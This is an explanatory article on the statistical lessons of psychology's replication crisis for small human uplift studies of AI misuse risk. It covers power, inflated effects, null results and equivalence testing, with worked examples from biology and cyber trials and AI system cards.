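# Lessons of psychology's replication crisis for small human studies of AI risk

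## What are human studies of AI risk, and what did psychology's replication crisis show?

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm gets an AI model, the other gets only ordinary tools such as web search, and everyone is scored on the same task. The uplift is the difference between the arms' scores. AI companies and governments use these studies for questions that tests of the model alone cannot settle, such as whether a chatbot helps an amateur with dangerous biology.

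Psychologists have run similar experiments for decades. In the 2010s they began to repeat large numbers of their own published experiments, and often did not get the original result. This became known as the replication crisis. It is relevant to uplift studies because they share many of the conditions behind it: few participants, high costs, and few attempts to run the same study twice.

### How the studies work and what they measure

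People differ in skill, patience and prior knowledge, and if they chose their own arm, the keenest might all choose the AI. Random assignment spreads those differences across the arms, so a large gap in the final results probably comes from the AI access.

The most elaborate trials are on biological misuse. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on a set of laboratory tasks. Both groups could search the web, but only one could use large language models, which the researchers blocked on the other group's laptops and network. Assessors judged success without knowing which group a participant was in. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

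The results were very different for biology problems that people solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with model access were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people without a science background alternated between having and not having AI from one task to the next. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, to work either with or without AI throughout.

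Cyber misuse studies follow the same plan. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 participants, half of them with AI tools, attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

Persuasion studies fit the definition less neatly, since the person whose behaviour the researchers measure may be the target of the AI and not its user. Typically, some people converse with a model, and researchers then compare their opinions with those of people who did not. Researchers also test whether models speed up AI research itself, which matters because faster development leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Much of the evidence on this comes from trials of software developers, though in one, by Becker and colleagues, AI access did not improve performance.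 In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite that trial as a reason to think the term "uplift study" is a misnomer.

All of these designs share two weaknesses. Participants know whether they have an AI, so part of any difference may come from what they expect of it. People in the comparison arm can also cheat by using AI. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients probably could not get the drug. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

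### Why decisions draw on them

Most AI evaluations score a model on a fixed set of questions. This allows comparisons between models but reveals little about what a person could do with one. Uplift studies measure that directly, and a company faces that question when it decides whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Many developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to test their models for dangerous biological capabilities, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts uplift studies among those tests in its *Issue Brief*. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own novice trials showed notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with samples of 8 to 10 people in some cases.

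Results can go out of date quickly. The RAND cyber trial showed no statistically significant uplift. Within months, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI systems of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. Both findings can be right because they concern different systems. A team repeating the first trial would have to decide which system to test.

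In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running human studies of AI risk. They discussed 16 distinct studies, some of them unpublished. Fifteen were randomised controlled trials with at least two arms. The median sample was 110 participants, with a range from under 20 to nearly 5,000, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Six studies dealt mainly with biology. Seven aimed, at least in part, to find out whether models could enable worst-case misuse by an attacker. Most recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

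These figures come from a convenience sample. The interviewers approached 53 experts, found many of them through referrals, and recruited only one from an AI company, so developers' internal trials are probably under-represented. Nearly all the studies used random assignment, which is a strength. The median sample of 110 people is less reassuring, since it leaves around 55 in each arm of a two-arm trial.

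### Reading a result

Suppose a trial puts 100 people in each group, and 30 succeed with AI access compared with 20 without it. The **effect size** is how large that difference is, which can be expressed as ten percentage points or a ratio of 1.5. When the outcome is a score rather than a pass or fail, researchers often give the effect size in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) or as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 where 0 means no relation.

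If access made no difference, the same 50 people would have succeeded in either arm. Randomly splitting all 200 people into two equal groups would then, by chance alone, produce a gap of ten or more successes in either direction about 14% of the time. The **p-value** is therefore about 0.14. It is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no effect. People often misread it as the probability that access does nothing.

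By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below a **significance threshold** of 0.05. The imaginary trial does not meet this threshold, so its result is null, but that does not show that there is no difference. A **false positive** is a significant result when no effect exists. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of a useless tool will produce one. A **false negative** is a nonsignificant result when an effect does exist. If AI access truly raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with 100 people per arm would miss the effect more than half the time.

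A **confidence interval** gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, so it is more informative than a verdict of significant or not. The method for computing a 95% interval captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. For the imaginary trial, the interval runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, which includes both no effect and a doubling of the success rate.

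Intervals in real studies can be even wider. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm and 5 of 76 in the internet arm completed the core sequence. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On that outcome alone, AI access might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

### The replication crisis

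In 2011 a group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration began a project to measure how often results in their field could be replicated. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports their replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Each team used the original materials where it could get them, asked the original authors to review its plan, and registered the plan publicly before it began. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications.

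Low statistical power in the replications does not easily explain the drop. Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. It averaged 92% in the replications, so about 89 of the 97 positive findings should have replicated if every original effect had been real and accurately estimated. Only 35 did. The p-values of the failed replications were scattered widely, so most had not just missed the significance threshold. The average effect size fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. About a quarter of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with half of those in cognitive psychology.

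That project covered one discipline and one year of articles. The US defence research agency DARPA later funded a far larger one, the SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE researchers reanalysed existing data and also ran new tests of published claims. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reports the results of attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics and education to psychology and sociology. By the most common measure, a significant result with the same pattern as the original, 55% of the claims replicated, or 49% when they were weighted so that each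 paper counted once. In about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant result with an opposing pattern.

Effects shrank more than in 2015. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, although the replications typically had more than twice as many participants. Replication rates varied only modestly between disciplines, which suggests the problem is not specific to psychology.

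Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful replication. A significance test treats a p-value of 0.049 as a success and one of 0.051 as a failure. Researchers can instead check whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval, pool the old and new data and see whether an effect remains, or ask the replication team for its judgement. The Open Science Collaboration tried all of these and got success rates between 36% and 68%. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 29% to 75%, with a median of 49%. The 75% figure comes from pooling, which includes the original data and so overstates success if the original effect was inflated. The 29% figure comes from checking whether the original effect fell within the replication's interval, which can count a replication as a failure even when it finds a larger effect. "About half" is a fair summary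 of the 2026 results, but it depends on which measure is used.

### Why some decline is normal

Even if every original study were honest and competent, effects would shrink somewhat on replication. Both projects chose almost entirely positive results to repeat. Any single estimate falls somewhat above or below the true effect by chance, and studies that overestimate it are more likely to reach statistical significance and so be chosen. A replication's estimate isn't selected for being high, so it is lower on average, a pattern called regression to the mean. Tyner and colleagues checked how much their own selection could matter by extracting every outcome, significant or not, from 200 papers. Almost 90% were significant, so selecting positive results excluded little, but the figure also suggests that the published literature had already been heavily filtered.

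Replications can also fail by chance or because circumstances have changed. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama or the current president, and either choice could test a different claim, depending on what made the original work. Tyner and colleagues warn that a single replication does not prove the original study right or wrong.

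Neither project shows exactly how much of the decline comes from ordinary regression and changed circumstances, and how much from worse habits. For anyone using such research to make decisions, the size of the drop matters more than its causes. A reader in 2018 who took a published effect in these fields at face value would typically have expected an effect more than twice as large as a careful repeat would find. Tyner and colleagues conclude that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence", and suggest that findings that guide policy may need a higher standard of replicability than exploratory work.

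The lesson applies only partly to uplift studies. Uplift trials often test a simpler question than psychology experiments do, namely whether a tool helps, and their median sample of 110 is not small compared with those of the psychology studies that the 2015 project examined. SCORE also excluded claims of no effect, so its replication rate doesn't measure how well null results replicate. The main result was null in both the biology trial by Hong and colleagues and RAND's cyber trial.

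However, researchers blame the crisis on mechanisms that have little to do with psychology as a subject. In small samples, chance can produce or exaggerate an effect. Analytic flexibility lets researchers choose among defensible outcomes, exclusions, scores and tests after seeing the data. Publication bias means that a result's chance of being published depends on what the result is.

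## How do small samples produce false and inflated effects?

In a trial with five people per arm, one unusually skilled participant can move an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points, compared with one point in a trial with 100 people per arm. Results from small trials therefore scatter widely around the true effect. Selecting the statistically significant results inflates effects most when trials are small, because an estimate from a small trial must be large to be significant, and much of its size is often due to chance.

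### What determines power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a stated size, and it is higher for large effects than for small ones. In a trial with 100 people per arm where 20% succeed without AI, power is about 88% if AI access truly raises the success rate to 40%, but only about 37% if it raises the rate to 30%. Detecting the smaller effect with 80% power, the level that public health studies usually require, would take roughly 290 people per arm.

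*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains that power also depends on the number of participants, the noise in the measurements and the number of comparisons. Sample size and noise determine the **standard error**, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth by chance. For two arms of n people each, with scores measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between their means is about √(2/n), so halving it requires four times as many people. An estimate is significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero, and power reaches 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

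A two-arm trial with 110 participants, the median sample size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, has about 74% power to detect a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but only about 18% power to detect an effect of 0.2.

The choice of task matters too. AI access can't raise the success rate much if nearly everyone in the comparison arm succeeds, and researchers have few successes to compare if almost nobody succeeds in either arm, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

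### How many significant findings are true

To work out how often a significant result comes from a real effect and not from chance, Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined three quantities: power, the significance threshold, and the prior probability, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true before anyone collects data. The formula can be written as:

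share of significant findings that are true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and one in five is true. With 18% power, they detect 36 of the 200 true ones. The 0.05 threshold also lets through 5% of the 800 false ones, which is 40. About 47% of the significant findings (36 of 76) are therefore true. With 80% power, the researchers would detect 160 true hypotheses and still get 40 false positives, so 80% of their significant findings would be true. Low power makes a significant finding more likely to be false because it reduces the number of true hypotheses detected while the number of false positives stays the same.

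Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the same calculation is simpler with odds. If one hypothesis in five is true, the prior odds are 1 to 4. A significant result multiplies those odds by power divided by the significance threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds by 3.6 at 18% power, giving 0.9 to 1, and by 16 at 80% power, giving 4 to 1.

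These figures assume that researchers analyse and report everything as planned. Ioannidis added a term for bias, meaning the share of analyses that should have given a null result but that researchers report as positive. If that share is 10%, the proportion of true findings in the example falls from 47% to 31% at low power and from 80% to 59% at high power, so larger samples do not remove this kind of error.

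Ioannidis estimated that a finding from a well-run, adequately powered randomised trial would be true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand, compared with about one in four for underpowered early-phase trials. He concluded that most published findings are false. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found the proof partly circular because the model assumes that even good studies can provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the chance of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, depending on the type of research, and that his equations work for any p-value.

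The formula is sounder than the headline conclusion. It correctly shows that power and prior probability matter, but its result depends on numbers that nobody can observe directly. It also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, an assumption that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines. Effects vary in size, and a tiny effect counts as "true" in the formula even if it would never change a decision.

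The prior is probably higher for uplift studies than in the example, because a capable chatbot plausibly helps people at least slightly with many tasks. With a prior of one half, 78% of significant findings would be true even at 18% power, and 94% at 80% power. A small uplift trial is therefore more likely to report the wrong size for a real effect than to report an effect that doesn't exist.

### Exaggerated effects and wrong signs

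Gelman and Carlin proposed a way to calculate how much a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate the true effect. A researcher assumes a true effect, using evidence from outside the study, then imagines repeating the study many times with the same standard error and keeps only the significant estimates. The **exaggeration ratio** is the average size of those estimates divided by the size of the true effect. A **wrong-sign error** occurs when a significant estimate has the opposite sign from the true effect, for example when AI access appears to harm performance but actually helps. Gelman and Carlin call exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a wrong sign a Type S (sign) error.

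Both problems get worse as power falls. The first and last rows of the table come from examples in their article, and the exaggeration ratios and wrong-sign rates in the other rows come from their formula.

| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Chance that a significant estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.1 | About 1 in a million |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
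| 17% | 1 | 2.5 | About 1% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 | About 5% |
| 6% | 0.25 | 9.7 | 24% |

The last row describes a real psychology study, whose researchers reported that women's voting preferences in the 2012 US presidential election differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Gelman and Carlin noted that Obama's support in polls had varied by only 7 points in total during the campaign, and took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. The standard error was 8.1 points. If the true effect were 2 points, the study would have had almost no chance of detecting it, and a statistically significant result would, on average, have greatly overestimated it.

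A sample of thousands of people can also be too small. Another of their examples is a study of 2,972 respondents, which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth are around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a statistically significant estimate would be about 25 times too large on average and have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. The same could happen in persuasion studies, which can have thousands of participants but may be measuring small shifts in opinion.

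Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that these calculations help little with designing studies or interpreting results, though they can be valuable in teaching. They prefer to test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum, and to report the **critical effect size**, the smallest estimate that would be significant in a given study. Lakens (2025) also called the concept of a wrong-sign error incoherent in a blog exchange, *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*. Gelman replied that the calculations rest on strong assumptions, as many statistical methods do, and that he still recommends them for studies judged by significance.

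Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effects, and they disagree mostly about which tool to use. The critical effect size has the practical advantage that researchers can calculate it without guessing the true effect, but they need such a guess to estimate how large the exaggeration is likely to be.

### A trial with ten people per arm

Suppose AI access truly improves scores by 0.5 standard deviations. That would be a substantial benefit, since the average person with AI would outscore about 69% of people without it. A team tests this with ten people who have AI and ten who don't.

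The standard error is √(2/10), or about 0.45 standard deviations. Because the team must also estimate the noise from only 20 people, an estimate has to be 2.10 standard errors from zero to be significant, slightly more than in a large sample. Multiplying 2.10 by the standard error gives a critical effect size of about 0.94.

Power is about 18%, so the team will probably get a null result. If it does get a significant positive result, the estimate must be at least 0.94, nearly double the true effect of 0.5. On average, significant estimates exaggerate the effect about 2.4 times, by Gelman and Carlin's formula. Only about one significant result in a hundred would have the wrong sign. The exaggeration doesn't require mistakes or dishonesty, because even a team that follows its plan perfectly cannot get a significant estimate close to 0.5.

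About 64 people per arm would give 80% power for this effect. Ten per arm would give the same power if the true effect were about 1.3 standard deviations, and exaggeration would then be slight. Small trials can therefore detect very large changes in what people can do. Some effects in uplift research may be that large, as the fourfold gain in accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggests.

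### The trials in Anthropic's system cards

Trials of this size have informed decisions about real models. One example appears in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who were given up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

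With eight people per arm, an observed difference must be at least about 1.07 standard deviations to be statistically significant, compared with 0.94 for ten. Power reaches 80% only for true effects of about 1.3 to 1.5. A significant difference would therefore be fairly good evidence of some uplift, but poor evidence of its size. That can be enough for a precautionary decision, because a company that would add safeguards for any sizeable uplift may not need to know whether the true effect is 0.7 or 1.4. The imprecision is a bigger problem if the company wants to compare the result with a fixed threshold or with an earlier model's result.

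Comparisons between models have become common. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both include virology uplift trials. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview card, gives the average number of critical failures in participants' work as 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. No participant produced a complete protocol. Taken literally, these averages mean that people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

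That could be a real difference, but with small groups, models often end up in the wrong order by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had ten people and that failures varied between people with a standard deviation of three. The difference of 1.0 between the two Opus models would then have a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 3.8. Even the difference of 2.3 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have an interval from about −0.5 to 5.1, which includes the possibility of no improvement. Readers need the group sizes and intervals as well as the averages to judge whether there is a trend.

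More recent decisions have relied heavily on expert judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), agrees with the conclusion but criticises its basis. The reviewers say the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

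When experts examine a model without a comparison group, the study has no uplift estimate to inflate, but a small panel can still mislead. If half of all qualified experts would judge a model unable to help, three experts chosen at random would all reach that verdict one time in eight. Experts chosen for their skill may be more reliable than a random draw, but three are too few to show how much experts disagree.

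The newest card, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), reaches the same conclusion about novel weapons. It states that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations and kept several of the weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1.

Bigger trials for every model would be hard to run at the current pace of releases. Claude Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing because it already had a more capable model, Mythos. He accepted the reasoning in that case but would have preferred Anthropic to keep up the habit of manual testing.

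### The Los Alamos study

A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was even smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Participants had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and an expert offered brief help to anyone who got stuck.

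The AI arm did better on every overall outcome. Romero-Severson and colleagues report counts but no confidence intervals. The intervals below were calculated from those counts with Newcombe's method, which suits small samples.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 (−16 to 73) |
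| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 (−31 to 60) |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20 (−32 to 60) |

On the first attempt, AI access appears to triple the success rate, but the interval runs from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. With five people per arm, the usual exact test is significant only if the arms differ by at least four successes, such as four of five against none, so the critical effect size is 80 percentage points. Even if AI access raised success from 20% to 60%, a study of this size would give a significant result only about 14% of the time, and any significant estimate would be at least double the true effect.

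Such a pattern is fragile. On the second attempt, two more people succeeded in the internet arm and one more in the AI arm, which cut the gap from 40 points to 20. The expert's help may also have raised success in both arms, so the results do not show what novices could do with only a chatbot or only the internet.

### Does a descriptive study need power?

Romero-Severson and colleagues call their work a pilot study and state that it lacked the power to produce significant results. They also argue that uplift studies in general should not be designed around power or formal hypothesis tests, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no test to be useful. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the AI, so that developers can learn how uplift happens and where safeguards might interrupt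 it.

In early runs, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused volunteers, and the team identified equipment handling as a likely point of failure. Later, people using o1 complained that its long answers slowed them down. These observations could help someone design a better trial or safeguard, and they don't depend on a significance test.

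The argument works less well as a general exemption. Variation between people is one of the main reasons to calculate power, since it adds noise that a small sample cannot average out. Whether power matters depends on what researchers claim. They can claim from a descriptive study that novices completed the procedure in both the AI and no-AI arms, and that particular errors occurred. They can also claim that a method is workable, or that a task is too easy to separate the arms, as the Los Alamos team concluded about its own task. They cannot claim that AI access raised the success rate, or by how much, because that is a comparison between arms. Romero-Severson and colleagues correctly say that their results are "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but the intervals show that the results are also consistent with no uplift and with some harm.

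Descriptive studies also need enough participants to observe rare problems. If a problem affects half of all novices, a group of five has a 97% chance of including someone who runs into it. If it affects one novice in 20, the chance is 23%. Rare outcomes are important in this field because one unusually capable novice could matter more than the average one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that supports the same conclusion. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI arm to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95% chance would require about 300. They add that small studies are not sufficient just because no sample size is objectively best.

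Gelman and Carlin warn that preliminary results, especially interesting ones, tend to overestimate effects and lead to follow-up studies that are too small. A team that based its plans on the 40-point difference in the Los Alamos pilot would calculate that it needed about 25 people per arm for 80% power. If AI access actually raised success from 20% to 30%, that follow-up would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the effect.

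## When does finding no effect show that a model adds little danger?

A null result can mean that a trial missed a real effect, but people often take it as evidence that there is no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles published between 2009 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding treated it as showing no effect.

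Psychology's reformers worried most about false positives. In AI risk research, missing a real effect can do more harm, because a company might release a model with weaker safeguards after a trial finds no effect. A null result supports that decision only if the data rule out effects large enough to matter.

### The trial by Hong and colleagues

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm.

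The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had safety training but no technical instruction, so they had to work out for themselves how to reach each goal. Participants in the AI arm could use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks, out of five tasks in total. Four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm achieved this, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). A one-sided test, which checks only whether the AI arm did better, gave a p-value of 0.76.

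The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Attendance was recorded after random assignment, so AI access could have influenced who kept coming, and the team did not adjust for testing several tasks.

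The press reported the main result as a null. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, AI models "provided no significant uplift" and still needed to improve as laboratory assistants. The first statement is accurate, but readers who saw only that statement would not know the data were also consistent with a doubling of the success rate.

### Why the trial could easily miss a doubling

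Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. Using pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. With those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power on a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold. But two of the three core tasks were much harder than expected. Only about 18% and 12% of the internet arm succeeded at them, compared with the 58.5% and 42% the team had assumed.

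As a result, just nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With two more successes in the AI arm, the ratio of its success rate to the internet arm's would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The AI arm would have needed 13 successes to the internet arm's five, or about 2.6 times the success rate, for a statistically significant result.

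Hong and colleagues used the internet arm's actual success rate to calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. A trial of this size would miss an effect that large almost two-thirds of the time.

The sample needed to detect a full doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

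people per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The study would have needed roughly 320 people per arm, or 640 in total, more than four times as many as took part.

Besides enlarging the sample, researchers could raise the comparison arm's success rate by choosing easier tasks or allowing more time. If 20% of that arm succeeded, about 80 people per arm would be enough to detect a doubling. Easier tasks may be less relevant to the dangerous activity, so extra time is the better option where the budget allows it. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, or larger pilot studies to forecast the success rate more realistically.

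### What the pooled estimate makes unlikely

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together to try to get more information from them. They used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions to give probabilities for different effect sizes. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

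AI access is therefore unlikely to increase success on a typical task by more than about 2.6 times (a probability of around 2.5%, if the statistical model is right). It could have no effect or slightly reduce success. Assuming a log-normal distribution, which fits the reported figures well, the probability that it at least doubles success is about 13%. That may be negligible for a study of office software, but it is harder to dismiss when the concern is a biological attack.

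Five tasks are also too few to estimate reliably what happens on a typical task. A limit on the gain for a single task does not apply to a project with many tasks, where gains can multiply. If AI access made each of three independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, a project that needs all three would be almost three times as likely to succeed.

The results for individual steps also suggest some benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted successive steps. Still, the trial gives little reason to conclude that the models were useless. Active Site says the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means a tripling, but less so if it means a doubling.

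### Testing whether an effect is small enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect. To support a claim that any effect is too small to matter, researchers can instead use **equivalence testing**. They first choose the **smallest effect of concern**, which is the smallest one that would change a decision about safeguards or release. They then assume that the effect is at least that large and test whether the data are incompatible with that assumption.

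Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of generic drugs, which regulators accept as equivalent to the original if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) adapts the method for psychologists and provides a spreadsheet and software. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against an upper bound and one against a lower bound. The 90% interval matches a threshold of 0.05 for each test because it leaves out 5% at each end.

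An example from Lakens's textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, shows how much sample size matters. Two groups differ in average mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers regard anything under half a point as too small to matter. With 15 people per group, the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the difference could be zero or large enough to matter. With 200 per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so the difference is statistically significant but just under the size that would matter.

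Uplift trials usually need only the upper bound, because evidence that a model made attackers less capable would not be a reason to add safeguards. For the core sequence, the method that Hong and colleagues used for their 95% interval gives a 90% interval from about 0.28 to 2.2. The trial can therefore rule out any increase of more than about 2.2 times at the 0.05 threshold. The table applies this result to four choices of the smallest effect of concern. The last column gives the approximate sample needed for an 80% chance of ruling out each increase if AI access makes no difference and 6.6% of people succeed in both arms.

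| Smallest effect of concern | Success rate with AI, if 6.6% succeed without it | Does the trial rule it out? | People per arm for an 80% chance of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | No | 1,070 |
| 2 times | 13% | No | 365 |
| 3 times | 20% | Yes | 145 |
| 5 times | 33% | Yes | 70 |

The same data support "no important uplift" if the smallest effect of concern is a tripling, but are inconclusive if it is a doubling. The conclusion about a tripling is also fragile, because two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the interval's upper end from 2.2 to 3.0.

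Researchers have to decide before seeing the results how large an effect would still count as little danger, because anyone who sets that bound afterward can choose the conclusion. Hong and colleagues planned their sample around the difference they expected, which is not the same as the smallest difference that would matter. For example, a team might expect a model to double the success rate and still want to know about a 50% increase.

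### Who should set the smallest effect of concern?

Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other things, what result would change practice. They offer no universal rule, and argue that some subjectivity is acceptable if researchers state and justify their bounds openly. Lakens's chapter describes more formal methods, such as comparing costs and benefits. Researchers used this method to calculate that training older drivers would still be worthwhile if it cut their collisions by 25%.

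Another way to set the bound is the "small telescopes" approach for repeat studies, which uses the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect. For a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues, that would be an odds ratio slightly below 2. This bound is convenient for judging whether a repeat contradicts the original, but it is poor for judging danger because it depends only on how many people the first team recruited.

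A cost-benefit calculation fits AI risk better, but it needs more than the ratio by which a model raises the success rate. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds about seven successes per 100 attempts, while doubling a rate of 1 in 10,000 adds one per 10,000. The harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Experts can estimate these quantities, but only very roughly. How much added risk to accept is a political judgement, and the people who bear the risk have a claim to a say in it.

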